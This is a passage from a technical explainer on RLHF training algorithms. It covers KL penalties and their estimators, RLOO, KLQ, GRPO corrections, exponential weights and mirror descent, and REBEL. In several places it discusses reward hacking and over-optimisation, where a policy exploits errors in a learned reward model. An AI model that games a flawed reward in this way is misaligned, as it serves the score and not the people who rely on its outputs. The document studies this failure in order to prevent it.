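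A fixed $\beta$ is probably not the best way to use the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* reports that lowering $\beta$ during training worked clearly better than keeping it constant, and that periodically replacing the reference policy worked even better.

### Adjusting beta to reach a target KL

The right $\beta$ is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores double, $\beta$ has to double as well to keep the same optimum. Ziegler and colleagues, whose 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* was the first to apply RLHF to language models, therefore chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

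$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

$\beta$ rises when the policy is too far from the starting model, which pulls the policy back, and falls when the policy is too close. The controller clips its error signal, not the probability ratios, to at most 0.2 in either direction. $\beta$ therefore changes by at most 2% per update and needs at least about 35 updates to double.

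With this controller, runs with different random seeds end at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare. The trainer still has to choose the target, and a target beyond the peak would steadily push the policy into over-optimisation. Lambert reports that most developers have since returned to a small constant $\beta$ or dropped the penalty.

### Back to Basics: removing the clip and the value model

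In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether RLHF needs PPO's value model and clipping. PPO was developed on agents that start from random behaviour, where gradients are noisy and large updates can be destructive. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that its gradients are therefore much less noisy, so the reduction in noise from a value model doesn't justify the bias it introduces, and clipping rarely affects the update.

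They tested both parts of this argument with learned reward models. Reward was highest when PPO's $\lambda$ was 1, the setting that relies least on the value model, and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k - 1$ as the baseline for each one:

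$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad R_i = r(x,y_i) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

A response's own reward doesn't enter its baseline, so the baseline adds no bias. The earlier group of five As, two Bs and one C was sampled from the starting model, where the penalty is still zero. The other seven rewards average 0.286 for an A, 0.214 for a B and 0.143 for the C. The advantages are therefore −0.286, 0.286 and 0.857, which equal the rewards minus the group mean, multiplied by 8/7. So the main difference between RLOO's advantages and GRPO's is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

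RLOO treats the whole response as one action and uses no clipping, probability ratios or value model. It keeps the KL penalty, which Ahmadian and colleagues call crucial because the model's text becomes less coherent without it.

They compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, using Pythia and Llama models with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those in the datasets:

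| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO without clipping, $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Treating the response as a single action added only 0.3 to 3 points on its own. Comparing several responses to the same prompt helped more consistently. RLOO averaged 61.3% with two responses and 61.9% with four. Even with two, it matched or beat RAFT, which sampled four responses and trained only on the best one, so RLOO made better use of its samples.

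The size of the gain over PPO is less reliable. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged only 17 tokens, against 61 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. On the Reddit task, Huang and colleagues' PPO results suggest that a carefully implemented PPO may match RLOO, although a different judge scored them. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation or ask people to judge the answers.

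Later experiments support the case against clipping only when the policy stays close to the one that sampled the responses. The policy stayed close in *Back to Basics*, where it changed slowly between batches, but not in Qi and colleagues' maths experiment, where training without a limit collapsed. Some later evidence also favours a value model, at least for KLQ, a different kind of algorithm.

### KLQ: fitting the optimum by regression

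KLQ, short for KL-regularised Q-learning, also works without clipping, but it doesn't use a policy gradient. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, start from the equation $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ and apply it to individual tokens. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token, the policy and a value model $V$ together define a prediction of the future penalised reward:

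$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s).$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and an estimate computed from the sampled responses. If a token leads to a better result than predicted, training can reduce the difference by raising the token's probability, the value of the preceding text, or both.

Brown and colleagues prove that exact KLQ updates match those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards the previous policy. The strength of this penalty is $\beta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ controls how far each estimate may move from the current prediction. All their experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which makes this penalty zero and leaves only the penalty towards the starting model, as in RLOO.

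Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on the same two kinds of task, using one-billion-parameter Pythia policies and learned reward models. The methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every $\beta$ they tried, but it judged only 32 prompts per dataset, so this is weak evidence. KLQ seemed to benefit from relying partly on its value model, contrary to what Ahmadian and colleagues found for PPO. But Brown and colleagues sampled only one response per prompt, so they could not compare responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model.

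### Where to put the penalty and how to estimate it

RLOO, like InstructGPT, puts the penalty in the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss. Both approaches estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the three common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Take the policy (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), whose KL divergence from the starting model is 0.032:

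| Estimator | If the sample is A | If it is B | If it is C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.154 | 0.182 | 0.693 | 0.032 |
| $k_2$ | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.240 | 0.036 |
| $k_3$ | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.193 | 0.032 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the correct average, while $k_2$ is biased. The values of $k_3$ vary less and are never negative, which makes $k_3$ attractive for monitoring a run. Some software instead sets negative values of $k_1$ to zero, which here would give an average of 0.124, almost four times the true value.

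An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, state the general rule for any quantity $f$ that depends on the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta + \nabla_\theta f\big].$$

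The term $f\,\nabla \log \pi$ accounts for changes in which responses the policy samples, and $\nabla f$ accounts for changes in $f$ itself. A penalty in the reward contributes only $f\,\nabla \log \pi$, because the optimiser treats rewards as constants, while a penalty in the loss contributes only $\nabla f$, because the optimiser treats the samples as fixed.

For the KL divergence, $f$ is $k_1$. The average of $\nabla k_1$ is zero, so the correct gradient is the average of $k_1 \nabla \log \pi$. Working through the other cases, with fresh samples and one decision per prompt, gives:

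| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when placed in the reward | Gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | correct | correct | zero on average |
| $k_2$ | biased | incorrect | correct |
| $k_3$ | correct | incorrect | that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |

When used in the loss, $k_2$ has the correct gradient even though it is a biased estimator, while $k_1$ adds only noise. GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss, which makes training reduce the KL divergence averaged over the reference policy instead of the current one. The two divergences are similar near the starting model and differ more as the policy moves away from it. In the example, the correct penalty gradient for C's parameter is 0.066, but $k_3$ gives 0.050 in the loss and 0.016 in the reward.

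Each token in a response affects the KL divergence at later tokens, but a penalty applied to each token separately in the loss ignores this effect. Putting $k_1$ in the reward and summing the penalties from each token onwards accounts for it.

### GRPO's penalty on old samples

When GRPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, the later steps use samples from an older version of the policy. GRPO's probability ratios correct for this in the reward term of the objective but not in the KL term. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is generally not the gradient of the intended objective.

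Suppose the starting model generated the batch and the policy has since moved to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). C appears half as often as it would if the current policy had generated the batch. GRPO's average penalty is therefore 0.022 instead of 0.032, and the gradient for C is 0.030 instead of 0.066. The penalty is too weak for the response whose probability has grown most, where over-optimisation is most likely.

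The correction is to multiply $k_3$ by the probability ratio $\pi/\mu$ and differentiate the ratio too. Differentiating the ratio adds the missing $f\,\nabla \log \pi$ term, so the average gradient is correct for both old and fresh samples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation (2026)* describes another 2025 analysis that reached the same conclusion about old samples.

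Zhang and colleagues included the correction in a family of methods called regularised policy gradient (RPG). On AIME problems with checkable answers, their best version scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO. The comparison doesn't show how much the corrected gradient contributed, because that version also clipped the importance weights and periodically updated the reference policy, and DAPO has no KL penalty.

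### Varying or removing the penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, compared several forms of the penalty directly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO and a reward model learned from human preferences. To save memory they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, here equal to about 0.2% of the model. They put the penalty in the reward and had a pool of language models compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

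| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 46.7% |
| $k_1$ with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| $k_2$ | 47.1% |
| $k_3$ | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far both policies are from their average. The win rates are all within about three points of each other, and removing the penalty didn't lower the win rate. By step 180, however, the policy without a penalty was about six times as far from the starting model as the one with $k_1$.

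The KL divergence also grew quickly with $k_3$, as expected from its weak gradient in the reward. $k_2$ should have had a weak effect too by the same calculation, but it restrained the policy well in practice, so the three-response example doesn't capture everything that happens in a real run.

Sun and colleagues found that win rates peaked at a moderate KL divergence, about 0.05 to 0.12 per token, and then declined. They recommend stopping early, which agrees with Gao's result. The penalty had a small benefit that wasn't reflected in the win rate. In biographies the models wrote, 39.4% of the factual claims were correct with a KL penalty and 38.4% without one.

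They suggest that LoRA itself keeps the policy close to the starting model, which would make the penalty less necessary. They could not test this explanation because they lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty.

### Recent runs with beta set to zero

Developers of reasoning models and agents now often set $\beta$ to zero. Lambert's examples include GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He also shows a GRPO run without a penalty on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The verifiable reward rose steadily, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably.

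In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose $\beta = 0$ for the final recipe. Instability increased when an agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five. Lambert attributes it mainly to drift from the sampling policy, which a penalty towards the starting model doesn't target. GLM-5 and Kimi instead drop gradients for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training policies. These recipes therefore still limit training when $\beta$ is zero.

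Reinforcement learning may also stay fairly close to the starting model without a penalty. *RL's Razor*, a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert cites, found that training on a policy's own samples tends to reach solutions closer to the original model than supervised training does, and that the KL divergence predicts how much the model forgets. But this tendency is only relative to supervised training, and it doesn't stop a policy from moving towards errors in a learned reward. Gao's PPO policies also trained on their own samples and still over-optimised.

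### When dropping the penalty is defensible

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when a program can check answers reliably and the task requires behaviour that the starting model rarely produces. There are then few reward errors for the penalty to protect against, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward still puts too much probability on bad answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed to hold the starting model. The trainer still needs a way to limit drift from the policy that generated the samples, particularly when the samples are old or the interactions are long.

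With a learned reward, it is reasonable to drop the penalty for short runs if the trainer regularly checks the policy against something other than the reward model, ideally fresh human judgments, and stops when that measure gets worse. Gao's results suggest that doing so need not reduce the true reward achieved. Without such a check, the trainer can't tell when the policy starts getting worse, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Given the early PPO failures, a KL penalty is the safer default for preference-based training.

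## Exponential weights: multiplying probabilities by exponentiated reward

With a KL penalty to the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward and then renormalises. Exponential weights repeats this update, each time starting from the previous round's policy, so the policy keeps moving towards the highest-scoring responses for as long as training lasts. Theorists can prove more about this rule than about clipping, but nobody can run it exactly on a language model.

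### The algorithm

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, and choose a step size $\eta$. Each round has three steps:

1. Multiply the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r(x,y)}$.
2. Divide by the normaliser, so that the probabilities add to one.
3. Make the result the new reference policy for the next round.

In symbols,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y' \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y')}}.$$

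With $\eta = 1$, the three-response example develops as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the previous policy | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.175 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.274 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.406 | 0.068 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.397 | 0.356 | 0.554 | 0.075 | 0.62 |
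| 4 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.692 | 0.067 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.273 | 0.665 | 0.801 | 0.051 | 1.59 |

C's probability more than doubles in the first round, whereas PPO's clip removes the incentive to raise it further once it has increased by 20%. Each round changes the policy only slightly in KL terms, but the changes all go in the same direction, so the policy ends up far from where it started.

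A trainer who keeps the starting model as the reference, with $\beta = 1$, gets the policy in the row for round 1 and stays there however long training lasts. The expected reward is then 0.27 instead of 0.80. This comparison flatters the moving reference, though, because the rounds simply compound:

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t \eta r(x,y)}.$$

After $t$ exact rounds, the policy equals the fixed-reference optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. Five rounds with $\eta = 1$ give the optimum for $\beta = 0.2$, and so does a single round with $\eta = 5$. If the rewards never change and the updates are exact, a fixed reference with a smaller $\beta$ can reach every policy that a moving reference can. Many small steps help only when these conditions don't hold, for example because the rewards are noisy or the trainer can only approximate each update.

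### Each round is a step of mirror descent

An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a multiple of the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent, which works for maximising as well as minimising, replaces the squared distance with another measure. If that measure is the KL divergence, the step is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) \Big\}.$$

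This is the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/\eta$ and the latest policy as the reference, so its solution is the multiplicative update. The linear approximation introduces no error because the expected reward for a prompt is linear in the response probabilities.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives the same rule from the negative entropy $\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$, the function that generates the KL divergence. Its gradient is $1 + \log \pi$, so mirror descent adds $\eta r$ to each log-probability instead of to the probability. Dividing by the normaliser is then enough to make the probabilities sum to one.

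Squared distance instead gives a rule that adds $\eta r$ to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. In the example, the probability of C would rise from 0.05 to 0.55 in the first round, and after the third round the policy would always answer C. Li and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* that this additive rule always reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of steps, while exponential weights only approaches one.

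The additive rule would be a poor choice for RLHF despite its speed, because it can give a large probability to a response that the policy almost never produces, such as a meaningless string that the reward model overrates. Exponential weights can increase the probability of such a response only in proportion to its current probability.

### The natural policy gradient

The multiplicative update is also a gradient method, if the trainer measures steps by their effect on the policy instead of by the change in the weights. The natural policy gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

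$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big],$$

which describes how quickly the KL divergence grows when the weights move in each direction. Where the matrix has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each choice, the result is exactly exponential weights. With one decision per prompt, each parameter rises by $\eta$ times its response's advantage. Using advantages instead of rewards makes no difference, because renormalising removes any constant added to all of them.

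In the example, the ordinary gradient raises C's parameter only half as fast as B's because C is rarer. The natural gradient removes the effect of rarity and leaves only the advantages, so C's parameter rises two and a half times as fast as B's. Five exact ordinary gradient steps of size 1 take the policy to (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), with most of the gain going to B. Five natural gradient steps of the same nominal size take it to the probabilities in the last row of the table above. The natural gradient steps also move the policy much further, which explains part of the difference in reward, but the preference for C over B comes from their direction.

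TRPO follows the same direction, but sets the length of the step with a KL limit instead of a fixed $\eta$.

### How fast exact updates converge

The speed of convergence depends on how often the starting model already gives a best response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures this by coverage, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of giving a best response. Smaller values are better. In the example, the starting model gives C one time in 20, so its coverage is 20, and a person sampling from it would need 20 attempts on average to see a C. For exact updates, the paper proves that

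$$J^\star - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\log C_0}{\eta t},$$

where $J^\star$ is the highest possible expected reward and $C_0$ is the coverage of the starting model. 

The proof follows the total probability $p_t$ of the best responses to one prompt. Let $r^\star$ be their reward, $J_t$ the policy's expected reward on that prompt, and $Z_t$ the normaliser when the update uses advantages. Adding up the update over the best responses gives

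$$\log \frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t} = \eta\,(r^\star - J_t) - \log Z_t.$$

Averaging the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one over the new policy gives a second equation:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t) = \eta\,(J_{t+1} - J_t) - \log Z_t.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the normaliser:

$$\eta\,(r^\star - J_{t+1}) = \log \frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\le\; \log \frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}.$$

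The gap remaining after a round is therefore at most the growth in the log-probability of the best responses, divided by $\eta$. Over $t$ rounds this growth adds up to $\log(p_t/p_0)$, which can't exceed $\log(1/p_0)$ because $p_t$ is at most 1. The expected reward never falls, so the last gap is the smallest, and $t$ times the last gap is at most the sum of all the gaps. The last gap is therefore at most $\log(1/p_0)/(\eta t)$, which is the bound for one prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the general bound, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

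After five rounds of the example, the bound is $\log(20)/5 = 0.60$, and the actual gap is 0.20. The five gaps add up to 2.27, and the five KL divergences between successive policies add up to 0.31. Their total equals the growth in C's log-probability, 2.59 (the figures are rounded). Most of the looseness comes from treating all five gaps as if they were as small as the last. The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement until the fourth round, because the starting model is only 0.825 below the best reward.

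Because the bound depends on the logarithm of coverage, a model that gives a best response once in a million attempts needs only 4.6 times as many rounds as one that gives it once in 20. Pretraining still makes a large difference. A uniform distribution over 500-token responses, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a single best response, would have a log-coverage of 5,756, compared with 3 for the once-in-20 model. The bound counts exact updates, however, and a trainer who learns rewards by sampling from the once-in-a-million model would have to generate about a million responses before seeing the first good one.

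*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* treats a whole response as one decision. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* covers the harder case, in which each action changes what happens later. Starting from a uniform policy over $n$ actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact advantages, it shows that the final policy's gap is at most

$$\frac{\log n}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\, T}.$$

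The number of possible situations doesn't appear in the bound, which matters for language models because every partial text is a different situation. The discount factor again makes the bound weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, total reward can be at most 100, and getting within 1 of the optimum can take up to 20,000 rounds. Without discounting, the bound is infinite, as TRPO's was.

### Regret when rewards change or contain noise

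Exponential weights is much older than RLHF. It is known as Hedge in online learning, which studies repeated decisions without assumptions about what comes next. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces it to work by Vovk in 1990 and Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. In each round, a learner assigns weights to $n$ options, often described as experts giving advice. It then sees every option's reward and multiplies each option's weight by a factor that increases with its reward. An opponent may choose the rewards in each round.

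Under these conditions no policy can be best in every round, so the theory bounds the regret relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a standard form for rewards between 0 and $B$. Writing $u$ for the fixed policy used as the comparison,

$$\text{regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_0)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta B^2 T}{8}.$$

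The first term is the regret from starting far from $u$, and it shrinks as the step size $\eta$ grows. The second is the regret from overreacting to rewards that may not last, and it grows with $\eta$. With a uniform start over $n$ options, the best choice of $\eta$ gives a regret of at most $B\sqrt{T \log n / 2}$. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) derives a bound twice as large from general facts about mirror descent.

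The same argument works from the example's starting model, with $\log 20$ in place of $\log n$. Over 1,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.15, and the regret is at most 39, or 0.039 per round. This bound applies to the average of all the policies used, whereas the bound for constant rewards applies to the final policy. Increasing $\eta$ always improves the bound for constant rewards, but with changing rewards $\eta$ has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

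Random noise is a mild case of changing rewards. Suppose the trainer measures every response's reward again each round, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5. After 100 rounds with $\eta = 1$, the true difference of 0.5 between C and B has added 50 to the log of their probability ratio, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only about 7. The errors largely cancel because some are positive and others negative.

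The Hedge bound fails if the trainer sees rewards only for the responses the policy samples. The usual remedy is to divide a sampled response's reward by its probability and count all other rewards as zero. This estimate is correct on average, but if C were sampled, its estimated reward would be 20, and one round with $\eta = 1$ would multiply its probability by $e^{20}$ before renormalising. Sampling B, the mediocre response, would raise its probability from 0.25 to 0.71.

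*Actor-Curator* (2026) analyses such estimates in mirror descent that chooses training problems for a language model. The same mathematics applies to choosing responses. The bound for each step includes the average squared size of the estimated losses. With one sample per round and losses between 0 and 1, this term can be as large as the number of options, so regret can grow with the square root of that number. This is manageable for a few dozen groups of training problems, but 500-token responses give $10^{2500}$ options, and the bound becomes too large to be useful. The bound treats all these responses as unrelated, whereas a language model can learn from one response about others like it.

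### Does the policy itself settle down?

Proving that the expected reward converges isn't enough to prove that the policy converges. If two responses have the same reward, a policy could keep shifting probability between them forever without losing any expected reward. The model's behaviour would then depend on when training stopped.

With exact exponential weights and one decision per prompt, two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor in every round, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The policy ends up giving only the highest-reward responses, in the same proportions as the starting model. This argument no longer works when a response consists of many decisions, because the value of an early token depends on what the current policy would write next, which changes during training.

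Li and Wei prove that the policy still converges to an optimal one, for any constant step size, even if there are several optimal policies. Their theorem covers discounted problems with finitely many states and exact values. It applies to the KL divergence and any other distance generated by a sum of separate terms, one for each action's probability. *Does Policy Mirror Descent Converge in Policy with Non-Decomposable Mirror Maps?* (2026) shows that the policy can fail to converge without this condition. In its three-action counterexample, the probability of the bad action tends to zero, but the split between the other two never settles.

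Li and Wei's analysis also explains why exponential weights eventually does much better than the $1/t$ bound. Once the policy is near the optimum, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\Delta}$ per round, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the best two responses. In the example $\Delta$ is 0.5, so each late round leaves about 61% of the gap. After ten rounds the gap is 0.017, while the bound is still 0.30. If the best two responses are nearly equal in value, this final phase is slow, but choosing the second best loses little reward.

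*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a fast rate from the beginning by restarting a basic method that has a $1/T$ guarantee for the final policy. Each restart uses the latest policy and value estimates, and each set of rounds halves the error bound, so the number of sets grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

### Why the exact rule can't run on a language model

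The normaliser is a sum over every possible response. A trainer can estimate it by averaging $e^{\eta r}$ over samples, which works tolerably when steps are small. In the first round of the example, the true value is 1.25, and the earlier group of five As, two Bs and one C gives an estimate of 1.38. With $\eta = 5$, the true value is 11.2, but the same group gives 22.2, and a group of six As and two Bs gives 3.8. At large step sizes, rare high-reward responses dominate the sum, and most groups don't contain them.

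Updating the probabilities token by token still requires a sum over possible responses. The correct factor for a token depends on the average exponentiated reward of all the responses that could follow it, and the reward model scores only finished responses.

Even a trainer who knew every reward and normaliser would usually be unable to set the new probabilities exactly, because the probabilities of different responses depend on the same weights. Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight, which changes the probabilities of B and C by the same factor. B always remains five times as likely as C, so the policy cannot make the first exact update, to (0.561, 0.330, 0.109). Its expected reward can at most approach 0.58, as its probabilities approach (0, 0.83, 0.17).

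*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that a softmax policy whose scores are linear in fixed features can represent the multiplicative update if and only if the reward is linear in the same features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The update then adds a fixed vector to the weights. Language models also change their features during training, so this is at best a simplified description of them. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* allows the update to be inexact. It fits the advantages by regression on the directions in which the weights can change the policy, and its guarantees include a term for the regression error. REBEL and the Kimi models use related regressions to approximate the update.

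Approximation also breaks an equivalence that holds for exact updates. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that exponential weights is equivalent to follow-the-regularised-leader, which chooses each new policy from the sum of all past feedback, with an entropy term to keep that policy spread out. But if each round updates the latest version of a neural network policy, the network's weights are the only record of earlier rounds, and any fitting errors stay in them.

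Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026), in *Policy as Data*, use the accumulated version. They store advantage estimates from recent rounds, train a network to predict their average $Z(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$, and turn its output into a policy with a softmax:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto e^{Z(s,a)/\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \lambda + \frac{\beta'}{t}.$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta'$ set the strength of the entropy terms. If $\lambda$ is zero and $Z$ is the exact average over all rounds, the method is exponential weights from a uniform start with step size $1/\beta'$. A positive $\lambda$ keeps some randomness in the policy permanently. The method beat PPO on six of eight simulated robotics tasks and eight of twelve Atari games, all with programmed rewards. These runs used a clipped form of the regression loss. Removing the clipping made a noticeable difference, so the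 theory did not make clipping unnecessary in practice. Peng and colleagues' error analysis has separate terms for old data, fitting errors, biased advantage estimates, limited storage and actions missing from the data. They don't claim that accumulating feedback converges faster in general, and they did not test the method on language models.

### What a moving reference gives up

The random errors in the noise example cancelled because the trainer measured every reward afresh. A trained reward model gives a response the same score each time, so its errors don't cancel. If it overrates a response by $e$, exponential weights multiplies that response's odds by an extra factor of $\exp(\eta e)$ in every round, or $\exp(t \eta e)$ after $t$ rounds.

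Suppose again that C is as bad as A, so that its true reward is 0 instead of 1. The reward model's error multiplies C's odds against A by 2.7 in the first round and by 148 over five rounds. The policy's true expected reward rises from 0.125 to 0.198 after three rounds, then drops to 0.136 after five and to 0.097, below its starting value, after six. The reward model's score rises throughout. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the true expected reward would have stayed at 0.165.

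The convergence bound applies to whatever reward the trainer supplies, so it doesn't protect against a flawed one. If the reward model scores C highest, the bound guarantees that the policy will approach always answering C. The bound is most useful with checkable rewards, where the highest-scoring response is usually correct.

With a moving reference, increasing the number of rounds has the same effect as increasing $1/\beta$. The trainer can therefore limit over-optimisation by limiting the number of rounds, much as Gao and colleagues did by stopping early.

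It is also possible to keep both references. Penalising distance from the latest policy with strength $1/\eta$ and distance from the starting model with strength $\beta$ gives the update

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big(\pi_t \; \pi_0^{\,\eta\beta}\; e^{\eta r}\big)^{1/(1+\eta\beta)}.$$

This resembles the pair of penalties that He and colleagues tested. The policy now converges to the fixed-reference optimum for $\beta$, whatever the step size, and each round divides the remaining distance in log-probability ratios by $1 + \eta\beta$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.38$, five rounds take the policy about 80% of the way to (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), which has nearly the highest true reward when the reward model is wrong about C. Li and Wei cite earlier proofs that, when such a penalty stays constant, expected reward also converges exponentially in problems with many decisions. Training again has a definite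 endpoint, but the trainer has to choose $\beta$ without knowing how large the reward model's errors are.

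## REBEL and the Kimi models: fitting the multiplicative update by regression

Nobody can run the exact multiplicative update on a language model, but its logarithm gives an equation that a trainer can check one response at a time:

$$\log \rho(y) = \eta\, r(x,y) - \log Z_t(x).$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before it, so the left-hand side is a log-ratio. The reward on the right comes from a reward model or a checker. A trainer can therefore fit the update by regression, sampling responses and adjusting the weights until the log-ratios match the right-hand side as closely as possible. The remaining difficulty is the log-partition term, $\log Z_t$, which is 0.222 in the three-response example with $\eta = 1$ but unknown for a real language model. The regression methods differ mainly in how they handle this term.

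### REBEL: subtracting one response from another

The log-partition term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels if we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn this difference into a loss. (This Gao is not the Gao of the over-optimisation study.) For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, REBEL minimises

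$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

In the example with $\eta = 1$, C's reward exceeds A's by 1, so a perfect fit multiplies C's odds against A by 2.72 and its odds against B by 1.65. Because the probabilities must add to one, these two factors give (0.561, 0.330, 0.109), the exact multiplicative update. The trainer then uses the new policy as $\pi_t$, samples two new responses per prompt and fits again.

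REBEL's first gradient step on a pair points in the same direction as RLOO's with two responses, because each response's reward serves as the other's baseline. The later steps differ because REBEL's gradient on the pair shrinks as the log-ratios approach their target and reverses if they overshoot, whereas PPO's clip only sets the gradient to zero.

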